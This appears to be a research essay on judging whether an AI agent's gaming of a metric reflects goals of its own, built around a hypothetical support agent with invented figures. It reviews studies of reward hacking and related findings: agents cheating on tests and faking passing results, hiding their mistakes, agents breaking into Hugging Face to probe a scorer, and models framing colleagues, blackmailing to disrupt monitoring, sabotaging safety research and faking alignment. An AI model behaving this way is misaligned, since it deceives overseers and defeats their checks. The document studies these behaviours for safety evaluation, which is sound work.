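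In a boat-racing game, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50. In another game, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score, so its true performance improved even though it used an unsafe route.

Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. The models could already find a nearby reward, so they never tried the strategy the designer wanted. Finer-grained rewards for individual steps didn't help, and prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the result. A forecaster can't fit the early part of a curve if the agent passes through it before the first measurement.

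### Discovery without further training

An agent can also change its behaviour during use, while its parameters stay the same. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text games and automatically recorded whether agents used them. In one experiment, agents played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and remembered the earlier games. Three models each completed 20 of these runs.

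The models often needed several games to find the planted opportunity, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again in later games. Two other models never cheated in this set-up. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the agent remembered where to find the answer. Some of the pattern may also come from differences between models, because a run with one hack is more likely to involve a model that hacks often.

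Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of discovering a shortcut in each game and always uses it afterwards. A test of separate single games would show a hacking rate of 5%. In ten-game runs with memory, about 40% of agents would be using the shortcut by the last game. If the support company clears its agent's memory between test tickets but not between real ones, its test could miss most of the shortcut use.

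The KL divergence from training can't explain such a jump, because training has ended. The agent's memory has changed the situation it acts in. A baseline would need a horizontal axis that measures experience during use, such as the number of tickets the agent remembers.

Telling the agents that they would be punished or replaced if they lost had little effect on cheating, and two models even cheated less under the more threatening prompts. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't stop it. Threats are different from optimization pressure, and a forecaster shouldn't use the effect of one to estimate the effect of the other.

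Agents can also pick up a shortcut from each other. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained some coding agents in a way that led them to hack, then showed their code as reference material to other agents that had not gone through this training. The table shows how often the second group's submissions contained confirmed hacks after they had seen 3, 5 or 10 examples from one of the trained agents.

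| Agent shown the examples | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

For Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B, hacking rose steadily with the number of examples, so plotting it against that number may give a usable curve. But a curve plotted against each agent's own training would not show this effect. The results also depend on which shortcut the agents see. When the examples came from a different trained agent, which mainly used another exploit, Claude Opus 4.7's hacking rate stayed between 15% and 19%.

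Hu and colleagues then removed the original hacking agent and passed code along a chain of agents that had not been trained to hack. On hard tasks, some of these chains kept producing hacks. A company with several agents therefore can't assume that each follows a separate curve.

### More capability does not mean more gaming

The evidence doesn't show newer agents hacking more than older ones, as they would if hacking simply increased with optimization and capability. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a system that repeatedly rewrote the software around a fixed language model. Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven that improved results on research tasks.

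The researchers then tested agents from this lineage on a separate task, speeding up programs for graphics processors. They again counted a result as hacking if the program ran faster on its own but didn't speed up the training of a whole model. The hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for an intermediate one and 32% for the final one. It was also 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

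This fall doesn't contradict the overoptimization experiments, because the system selected rewrites using scores hidden from the agent being rewritten. Those scores were closer to real quality than the visible ones, so selection may have favoured agents whose work held up in new tests. The final agent's instructions also reminded the model that hidden data would decide its score. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites reduced hacking.

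The sample is also small. Each rate comes from 38 combinations of a program and a model, so the fall from 55% to 32% is a change from 21 cases to 12. The last step, from 39% to 32%, is a difference of three cases. The direction is plausible, but these data can't establish the shape of a curve.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared models from several developers on 154 hard programming problems. Its May 2026 revision includes models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Overall, hacking showed no significant trend by release date, but among Anthropic's reasoning models it declined as the models solved more problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked unusually often on problems with sound tests.

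On a fixed set of problems, hacking can seem to decline even if models have become more inclined to hack. Suppose an older model solves 40% of problems honestly and cheats on 10% of the rest, for an overall cheating rate of 6%. A newer model solves 90% honestly and cheats on 30% of the rest, for an overall rate of 3%. The overall rate has halved, although the newer model is three times as likely to cheat when it can't solve a problem. Gabor and colleagues warn that hacking may have moved to harder tasks in this way.

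Their own results show how much solvability matters. Nine of the problems had faulty tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Codex running GPT-5 cheated on four of these nine problems and on one of the other 145. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on three of the nine and three of the 145. Roth and colleagues likewise found that most models cheated more as the games became harder.

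A shortcut also gains more on harder tasks. One that always passes adds 10 percentage points to the pass rate if honest attempts pass 90% of the time, and 70 points if they pass 30% of the time. Training would therefore favour the shortcut much more strongly on the harder tasks, even with the same algorithm and number of steps. The support company would need to compare agents on tickets that are equally difficult for each, which may mean giving the stronger agent harder tickets.

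### Agents that study the scorer

Cheating can distort even measurements of what frontier systems are capable of. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

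The two estimates differ by a factor of about 24, although they describe the same model and attempts. This is another problem with using the proxy score to measure optimization pressure, because a score can also rise when the evaluator changes how it treats suspicious attempts.

METR's August 2026 report describes conduct that resembles the original experiments even less. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

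The policies that Gao and colleagues studied could do nothing like this. They had no tools to investigate or change the scorer, and they carried nothing they learned from one answer to the next except through training. The study's curves show what happens when optimization selects answers that a flawed scorer rates highly, but not how often an agent will search for the flaws, which is part of adversarial Goodhart.

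Investigating a scorer may also not show up on the curve right away. It takes steps that could have gone to the task and doesn't raise the proxy score by itself, so the score could stay flat or even fall. If the agent then learns how to exploit the scorer, the score could jump within the same run. Two agents with the same score and the same training could therefore soon behave very differently, because only one has found out how its work is graded.

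The gold reward would also not measure much of the harm. In the reward-model experiments, it measured the quality of an answer, and a bad answer affected nothing else. An agent that breaks into another company's systems can still hand in excellent work. The support company could check every fault record, find no errors, and still not know what its agent had done to learn how tickets are scored.

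## Building a baseline: a worked procedure

This procedure is reconstructed from the results so far, and nobody seems to have tried it as a whole. All figures for the support agent are invented and describe record accuracy, the share of fault records that name the right cause. Accuracy was 85% before the company trained the agent on closures and is now 60%. Fewer records are usable than accurate, because an accurate record can still leave out details that engineers need. The company wants to know how much of the 25-point fall in accuracy the pressure on closures would have caused by itself.

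### Checking the unmeasured tasks

The company writes down in advance its list of unmeasured tasks, how engineers will grade them, and which results it will discard. Gao and colleagues left out two very small proxy reward models that did little better than chance and didn't fit the trend. That was probably reasonable, but a company that drops inconvenient points after seeing the results will get a curve that looks more reliable than it is. Wang, Du and colleagues fixed their hypotheses, measures and decision rules before each experiment and logged every later change.

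Engineers then grade a random sample of records, and their grades must never affect the agent's score. Wang, Du and colleagues tested what happens when such checks enter training. In some runs, they gave a random share of answers the gold reward instead of the proxy reward, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. The gold reward was then "no longer a neutral evaluator", so they used outside judges to measure quality in those runs. The support company would have the same problem if a manager chose a new prompt based on the engineers' grades. To use grades to improve the agent, the company needs a second sample for the baseline.

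The sample should be random because checking only suspicious tickets would overstate the failure rate. The set of suspicious tickets can also change as the agent changes. Wang, Du and colleagues designed a targeted audit to check the 5% of answers that one proxy favoured most over another. As training changed the policy, the share it checked rose to 8.2%. They also found weak evidence that the policy was learning to stay just below the audit threshold.

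The graders shouldn't know which version of the agent wrote a record. If a language model does the grading, it should come from a different model family than the agents. Reward models in the same experiment overrated answers from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than other reward models did. If the company compared agents from two families, this bias could look like a deviation.

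### Raising the pressure in known steps

The company needs a reference agent that it can put under known amounts of pressure. It takes a copy of the support agent saved before its training on closures and trains that copy in a test environment, with the same algorithm, tools and prompt. It saves the copy at six levels of pressure, and engineers grade the agent's records at each level. The company repeats the run several times because training runs with identical setups can differ considerably.

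Because the training algorithm is the same for both agents, $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, can serve as the scale. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues then gives the change in record accuracy:

$$\text{change} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The company estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from only the four lowest levels and holds back the two highest as a test. In this example, $\alpha$ is −1.89 and $\beta$ is 0.81, in percentage points. The negative $\alpha$ means the records get worse almost from the start.

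| $d$ | KL (nats) | Average measured fall | Fall according to the curve | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Fitting |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.9 | Fitting |
| 3 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.3 | Fitting |
| 4 | 16 | 12.0 | 12.1 | Fitting |
| 5 | 25 | 15.1 | 16.0 | Testing |
| 6 | 36 | 21.4 | 20.0 | Testing |

The curve's predictions at the two test levels are off by 0.9 and 1.4 points, so the company can use it with some confidence up to $d = 6$. If accuracy had fallen by 45 points at the highest level, that would probably have meant the reference agent had found a shortcut. The company would then have to abandon the formula above $d = 4$ and rely on direct measurements. It needs to run the same test on the curve for every other task on its list.

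Because the company has deployed a single agent and not an average of several, it also needs a prediction interval, a range that should contain the result for 95% of agents shaped only by the metric. Three sources of error matter here. If engineers grade 1,000 records from before training and 1,000 from after, chance in the choice of records gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. Suppose that differences between training runs add 1.5 points and uncertainty about the curve adds 1.0. If the errors are independent, the half-width of the interval is

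$$1.96\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 5 \text{ points}$$

At $d = 4$, the forecast is thus a fall of 12 points, with an interval from 7 to 17.

The multiplier of 1.96 is right only if the company knows the size of each error well. If it has estimated the variation between runs from just three runs, the multiplier for that part of the error should be 4.3, which widens the interval to roughly 4 to 20. Adding training runs would improve the estimate more than refining the formula would.

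### Comparing the deployed agent

The deployed agent's KL divergence is 16 nats, so $d = 4$. Its accuracy fell by 25 points, which is a deviation of 13 points from the baseline and 8 points beyond the top of the interval. The best estimate of the unexplained fall is therefore 13 points, or 8 if optimizing the metric lowered accuracy by as much as the interval allows.

Now suppose the company underestimated the pressure because it counted only the training, when its software also retries each ticket until an attempt closes it. Adding the same retries to the reference agent raises the predicted fall to 20 points, the same as for training alone at $d = 6$. The interval is also wider and runs from 12 to 28 points, because training runs differ more under heavier pressure.

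| Pressure counted | Predicted fall | Interval | Observed fall | Deviation | Beyond the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 12 | 7 to 17 | 25 | 13 | 8 |
| Training and retries | 20 | 12 to 28 | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The agent and its records are the same in both rows, but in the second the company has no reason to look for another cause. It should therefore calculate how far off its pressure estimate would have to be to change the verdict. If the top of the interval rises steadily from 17 at $d = 4$ to 28 at $d = 6$, it reaches 25 at about $d = 5.5$, or 30 nats. The original verdict holds unless the true pressure was equivalent to at least nearly twice the measured KL divergence.

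The company can catch this kind of mistake by checking the closure rate. If the deployed agent closes as many tickets as the reference agent did at $d = 6$, but its KL divergence suggests $d = 4$, the company has probably missed a source of pressure.

### Choosing the reference agent

An earlier copy of the same agent is the best reference because every difference between the reference and the deployed agent is another possible explanation for a deviation. A company that rents its agent may not have such a copy. Suppose it uses a weaker model whose accuracy falls from 50% to 38% under the same pressure, a loss of 12 percentage points, or 24% of its accurate records. The predicted loss for the deployed agent, which starts at 85%, is 12 points if it should lose the same number of points as the weaker model, or about 20 if it should lose the same proportion. The verdict would depend on which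 prediction the company used, and the weaker model's data can't show which is right.

A different starting skill can also change how much there is to gain honestly, as Wang, Du and colleagues suspected of their Llama policies.

Tools and prompts matter because they change how much work a good record takes. If the reference agent can't search the logs automatically, it needs more steps to find the cause of a fault, so training on closures will discourage it more strongly from looking for one. The baseline will then be too high, and a deployed agent with a log search will look unusually conscientious. The baseline will also be too high if only the deployed agent's prompt asks for a cause in every record.

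A reference agent that already has unwanted goals distorts the baseline. If the earlier copy used as the reference tends to hide its mistakes, its accuracy might fall by 22 points at $d = 4$, and the deviation would be only 3 points. Fitting the curve only to faults that the agent didn't cause reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because training on a metric can produce something like a goal. High-pressure levels test the curve best, but the reference agent is also most likely to have changed in this way at those levels.

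If the company has several reference agents and none is clearly the best, it can run the procedure with each. If the predictions were 9, 12 and 19 points, the interval from 7 to 17 would be too narrow, even if the formula for its half-width produced it.

### Ordinary causes that look like gaming

A score can rise while results disappoint even if nobody is gaming anything. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone. Together, they raised the number of commits by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

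If commits were the proxy and releases the gold reward, these percentages would give a capture index of 0.83. But Demirer and colleagues propose that people are the bottleneck. Someone has to review the new code, combine it with other changes and prepare a release, and AI has sped up these stages much less than writing code. In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor $A$ and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

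$$\left(0.75A^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

The two constants in this formula were chosen to match the results for autocomplete. Doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 43%. After five stages, from lines of code to releases, the gain is only 8%. Even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%.

The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. The researchers could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so worse code may account for part of the gap. They do address the objection that AI simply writes longer code, which could inflate the number of lines but not, by itself, the number of commits or releases. The average commit also didn't get smaller.

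The support company would see a similar gap if it measured quality by the number of bugs fixed, because closures could double while the same few engineers fixed the same number of bugs each week. It should grade the records themselves, before anyone edits them. Suppose the agent used to write 100 records a day, of which 70 were accurate, and a reviewer corrected 15 of the others, so the company measured 85% accuracy. If the agent now writes 200 records a day, just as carefully, 140 are accurate and the reviewer still corrects 15. Measured accuracy drops to 77.5%, although the agent's own accuracy is still 70%.

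The formula also illustrates the danger of a poor reference. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, whereas newer agents that work alongside a developer also help with later stages. From these agents' effect on lines of code, the formula predicts about 20% more pull requests (proposals to add finished changes to a project), but the researchers measured 65% more. They expected such a gap and used it as evidence that the agents help with more stages. A forecaster who didn't know that the agents differ from autocomplete in this way would have found the gap puzzling.

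Demirer and colleagues also tried their method on a paid GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting effect on commits. The support company can run a similar check by leaving one reference run out of the fit and judging it as if it were the deployed agent. A sound procedure should rarely flag that run, but a 95% interval still gives a false alarm in one case out of 20. If the company judges ten independent tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so it should use wider intervals when it tests many tasks.

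### Separating random failures

The agent's records may also have become less reliable without becoming worse in any consistent way. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give a fixed model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divide its errors into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the inconsistent part.

For a record that is either right or wrong, the calculation is simple. Suppose the agent gets a given ticket right with probability $p$. Its error rate is $1-p$, which splits into

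$$1-p = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Two agents can both be wrong 40% of the time but differ in how consistently they fail. One has a 40% chance of failing on each ticket. Its squared bias is 0.16 and its variance is 0.24, so 60% of its error is inconsistent. The other always fails on the same 40% of tickets and always succeeds on the rest, so none of its error is inconsistent. The company can't use live tickets to tell the two agents apart, because an agent handles each ticket only once. It needs repeated attempts in a test environment, and two per ticket are too few because half of the variance would, on average, show up as bias.

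Suppose the company makes 30 attempts at each ticket with all three versions of the agent and gets these results, in percentage points of error:

| | Before training | Reference agent at $d = 4$ | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 9 | 17 | 19 |
| Inconsistent | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| Total error | 15 | 27 | 40 |

Of the 13-point deviation, 11 points are inconsistent and 2 are systematic, so the company should first look for causes of erratic work, such as longer tasks or a tool that sometimes fails. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models from 2025 reasoned or acted, the larger the inconsistent share of their error on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Larger models were more consistent on some tasks and less consistent on others.

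Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so sorting questions by length doesn't show that length causes inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's experiments are compatible with other conclusions. Hägele and colleagues partly control for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again less consistent, although about as accurate. But an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong.

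Neither the consistent nor the inconsistent part of the error has a single cause. If training makes the agent skip the diagnosis in a random 40% of attempts, the metric has caused an inconsistent failure. An agent that hides its mistakes only some of the time would also add to the variance. And an agent can be consistently wrong because it lacks the ability to do better, as *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, a researcher on the Hot Mess paper agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the inconsistent part mixes failures with different causes and remedies.

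Hägele and colleagues split the bias further into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developer intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, where the right answer was also the target. It may be large for the support agent, because the company trained the agent on closures but also wanted good records. Repeated attempts by the deployed agent can't separate the two parts, so estimating how much systematic error the mismatch produces requires the reference agent.

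### When not to attempt it

The procedure isn't worth doing if the company can grade only a few records. With 50 records from before training and 50 from after, chance alone gives the measured fall a margin of error of about 17 points either way. A measured fall of 25 points would be compatible with a true fall of 12, even if the company knew the baseline exactly. Rare tasks have the same problem. If only one ticket in 200 involves a fault that the agent caused, the company has to go through 20,000 tickets to collect 100 of them.

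The baseline also fails when the metric changes. If the company added customer ratings to the score halfway through training, a curve for closures alone applies only to the first half. The company could train a new reference agent on the same sequence of scores, but if the score changes every month, each baseline will be out of date before it is ready.

Finally, the company needs a quality check that is independent of the score. If the only available judge is the one the agent was trained to satisfy, it may keep passing the records however bad they become, and both the baseline and the deviation will be meaningless. In that case, the company would learn more by paying engineers to read 100 random records than by fitting a curve.

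## What a deviation would say about an agent's goals

In the worked example, the support agent's record accuracy fell 13 points further than the baseline predicted. To conclude that the agent has a goal of its own, the company needs three premises:

1. The baseline is right for this metric.
2. The company measured the optimization pressure correctly.
3. No other cause explains the excess neglect.

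If all three hold, the argument goes, the excess neglect comes from the agent's goals.

How far a deviation should change the company's mind depends on how often agents without such a goal produce one. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that its agent hides its own mistakes. Suppose also that 60% of agents that hide mistakes would show a deviation beyond the interval, and that 20% of other agents would too, because baselines are often wrong. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of

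$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 14\%$$

A correct 95% interval leaves 2.5% of results above its upper end. If the company checked its premises well enough that only 2.5% of the other agents showed such a deviation, the probability would be 56%.

### Doubts about the premises

The baseline may be wrong because the reference agent didn't have the same opportunities as the deployed one. In one of their Wordle experiments, Roth and colleagues varied how hard the answer file was to find, from in plain view to encrypted and buried among many folders. Agents cheated less when the file was better hidden. Two of the five models cheated in every run when the file was in plain view and in none at any harder level. If the support company's test environment hid a shortcut even slightly better than its live system does, the baseline could miss it entirely.

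The company can test this by running the deployed agent in the reference agent's test environment. If the excess neglect disappears there, the deployment environment probably caused it, although an agent that behaves better when it suspects a test would produce the same result.

The same training can have different effects depending on what a model already knows, which is a problem for the second premise because it treats pressure as a single quantity. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models on programming tasks with three known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most set-ups. When the models had instead learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents, two of them never started hacking. Khalifa and colleagues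 point out that many studies leave open whether hacking comes purely from reinforcement learning or was already latent after earlier training.

An earlier copy of the deployed agent has the same prior knowledge. The remaining risk is that the agent learned something after the company saved the copy, for instance from notes other agents left in a shared memory.

The third premise is harder to defend, since nobody can list every possible cause. Some causes can change an agent's behaviour while its training and its metric stay the same. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) looked for one such cause inside models. The researchers had models write stories about everyday tasks that went well or badly, with no cheating in them, and compared the models' internal activations between the two kinds of story. The average difference gave a direction that represents a task going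 badly.

They then subtracted some of this direction from the activations of Qwen3.6-27B while it worked on an impossible coding task. This reduced cheating from 97% of runs to 39%. The model still recognized that the tests contradicted the task, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. On a second task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%. Subtracting twice as much on the first task ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

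These steering results come from two tasks and one model. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the state was as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Still, a month of frustrating tickets might make the support agent's records worse without any change in its goals.

The best reply is that if the company suspects the agent of hiding mistakes, it only has to exclude causes that affect faults the agent introduced more than other faults. Frustration, for example, should make the records vague for both kinds of fault, as long as the faults are equally difficult.

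Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't identify the agent's goal. An agent that spends extra time reassuring worried customers may also neglect its records more than the metric predicts, and the company might not mind.

### When pressure creates the goal

The most serious objection is that calculating a deviation treats pressure and goals as separate causes of neglect, and they may not be. Training on closures might give the agent a goal, which then causes the neglect. In that case, all of the neglect comes from pressure and much of it also comes from a goal, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

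Experiments on emergent misalignment give this objection some support. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of harmless cheating. Their dataset has 1,073 tasks of 35 types, including 100 coding tasks, and each prompt describes a flawed grading method. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives the example of a thank-you note graded by counting phrases like "grateful". The trained models went on to exploit new graders, and some of them also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading. However, the models learned by imitating examples, so the experiment doesn't show that optimization pressure alone would have the same effect.

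Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training. Prompts or synthetic documents first described three loopholes to the models, such as ending the program before any test could fail. Models that learned to exploit these loopholes went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, even though the models still hacked.

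Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce these results with open models and found much less misalignment. The table shows the four runs that learned to hack from synthetic documents alone. The overall score averages several tests. In the "framing" test, the model runs a trading desk and can fabricate a violation by a human colleague to expand its role. In the "monitoring" test, it can use blackmail to stop a system that would detect misalignment.

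| Model and run | Overall misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from the framing test, and runs of the same model differed widely. The 7-billion-parameter model also became slightly more misaligned when Golechha and colleagues trained it with the loopholes closed, so hacking doesn't account for all of its score. They also couldn't confirm that inoculation prompting helped, and they agreed in the comments on their post that low rates and wide error bars made that part hard to interpret.

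A second replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), found a clearer effect. It trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose when the model began to hack, and it didn't rise in runs that never learned to. In this replication, models that hacked under an inoculation prompt behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never hacked.

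They also tried to instil the same idea before the reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers then favoured hacking, even when it was challenged, but training on the flawed tests made it more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to split the nine runs into groups of four and five, this one has the largest difference in averages, so the probability of getting it by chance is 1/126, or 0.8%.

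Both groups ended up hacking in nearly 100% of attempts, but they differed in their wider misbehaviour. Part of that difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents themselves caused some misalignment, and Jose and Stastny used only one model and one training environment. Still, their result makes it hard to infer an agent's goals from how much it games a metric.

These experiments measured misbehaviour in staged scenarios, which is not quite the same as measuring goals. But some researchers already think flawed rewards are likely to produce goals. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that a model that learns shortcuts can also learn to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* assumes that rewards can shape a model's motives. It proposes giving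 a model a relatively harmless motive in advance, so that flawed rewards strengthen that motive instead of a dangerous one.

### A distinction about behaviour

The company can still distinguish pressure from goals by testing whether the neglect changes when the metric does. Suppose the agent learned to hide its mistakes because admitting them reopened old tickets and lowered its closure score. The company then changes the metric so that admitting a mistake raises the score. If the agent starts admitting mistakes, its neglect depended on the metric. If it keeps hiding them even though this now gives it a lower score, it is pursuing something the new metric doesn't explain, even though the old one produced it.

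This reply keeps the distinction, but it means the subtraction can't show what share of the neglect goals caused. The 13-point deviation is only a reason to run further tests, and those tests would still be needed if the deviation were zero.

The line between a habit and a goal also isn't sharp. Enough training on the new score might change almost any behaviour, including one that began as a goal, and an old habit may persist for a while because training hasn't yet removed it. The company would need to measure how quickly the reference agent's habits adapt to the new score, then check whether the deployed agent's hiding lasts much longer.

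### Why a match does not clear an agent

Some agents with goals of their own would neglect exactly as much as the baseline predicts. Suppose the support agent cares only about its closure score. It works on records only when they help it close tickets, which is what the metric encourages, so the deviation is zero. This agent is as likely to match the baseline as one with a mere habit, so a match doesn't change the company's estimate. A match is evidence against the agent hiding mistakes, but it only lowers the probability in the earlier example from 5% to 2.6%.

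Aims that merely coincide with the metric have the same effect. Redwood Research, a group that studies risks from misaligned AI, gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the long run. This AI has a reason to do well in training, because it can make more paperclips if developers deploy it. Similarly, an agent that wants to stay in service will close tickets as long as the company keeps the agents that close the most.

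Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a training score can't show which of three kinds of motivation developers have produced, because AIs with any of the three would behave almost identically in training and score about equally well. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something close to it, such as being deployed. A schemer wants something else and seeks deployment as a means to it. The third kind is a patchwork of narrower motives that together happen to produce a high score.

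Reward-seekers are one type of fitness-seeker, and *Fitness-Seekers* expects developers to notice them fairly easily at first. Developers could run an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer an AI control over its own training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker should accept and set its reward to the maximum, since it doesn't care what happens afterwards. But it may not believe the offer, and training on the results may make it more suspicious. An agent that wants to stay in service would probably decline, so an agent that declines could still be a fitness-seeker.

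Training may not produce reward-seekers at all. Reward changes a model's parameters after the model has acted, and the model doesn't have to want reward or even represent it. A coding agent that rewrites a test may want the test to pass, or it may be repeating a move that worked before. *Fitness-Seekers* partly agrees. It distinguishes fixed tricks, such as writing the expected answer into the code, from fitness-seeking, and it says fitness-seekers are far from certain to emerge. Its case for them rests mostly on simplicity, since a single goal that applies everywhere might get reinforced more often than many narrow ones. A later analysis, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes itself as speculation and says much of it might turn out to be wrong.

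The best evidence against the critics is the finding by Højmark and colleagues that reward-seeking tended to increase while OpenAI trained o3. But this doesn't show that the score was the model's only aim. A company should test for reward-seeking, but it has little basis for assuming that a model does it.

### Tests that change the metric

The company can retrain the agent on a new score, or it can tell the agent that the score has changed without retraining it. Telling the agent is more informative, because an agent acting from habit should mostly keep behaving the same way, while an agent that acts on its beliefs about the score can change its behavior immediately.

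The table compares four explanations for poor fault records. A habit left by the metric is the one that the incentive-only baseline describes.

| Test | Habit left by the metric | Seeks a high score | Hides its own mistakes | Lacks the skill | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the size of the deviation | Near zero | Near zero | Above zero, unless the reference agent also hides mistakes | Above zero if the reference agent has the skill | **No** |
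| Retrain with records scored | Records recover | Records recover | Records recover or look tidy but name the wrong cause | Records recover if training teaches the skill | **No** |
| Announce that nothing is scored | Neglect continues | Unclear | Neglect continues for its own faults | Neglect continues | **No** |
| Announce that records are scored | Little change | Records improve at once | Records improve except for its own faults | Little change | Partly |
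| Announce a score for something else | Same tasks suffer | Neglect moves to whatever the new score omits | Records of its own faults stay poor | Same tasks suffer | Partly |
| Compare its own faults with others under several scores | No gap | No consistent gap | Gap under every score | No gap if equally difficult | Yes, for hiding mistakes |

Retraining the agent with the records scored is the obvious remedy, but it does little to distinguish the explanations, because the average record should recover under most of them. Removing the score doesn't help much either. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, it is quite uncertain what a reward-seeker does when it sees no reward to pursue, but it may act as though it were still in training. It would then behave the same way as an agent acting out of habit. This is another problem for Wang and Huang's proposal to estimate their parameter $\lambda$ by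 comparing behaviour with and without evaluation.

Announcing that records are scored may not separate obedience from reward-seeking, because an obedient agent may improve its records if it infers that the company wants better ones. To separate the two, the announcement has to describe a score that rewards something the company doesn't want. The company could say, for example, that engineers prefer short records but that the grader gives more points for long ones. An obedient agent should then write short records, while a reward-seeker should write long ones.

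A second metric can reveal differences between models that the first one misses, as Khursheed and colleagues found. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then trained these versions and the original model with reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking in coding tasks. The original model's hacking rate on one set of impossible coding problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the rule-trained versions also learned to hack. On the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, however, the rule-trained versions still hacked less than the original model, as they had before the coding training, so part of the earlier training seems to have survived. A company that tested only coding could have concluded that all of it had been lost.

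The last test in the table examines whether the neglect serves one end whatever the metric. In a test environment, the company can give the agent identical faults and change only the log, so that half the time it names the agent's own earlier change as the cause and half the time someone else's. The two sets of faults are then equally difficult. These invented results show record accuracy for faults caused by others, followed by faults the agent caused:

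| Announced score | Habit | Seeks a high score | Hides its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% | 65% / 40% |
| Customer ratings | 60% / 60% | 55% / 55% | 66% / 41% |
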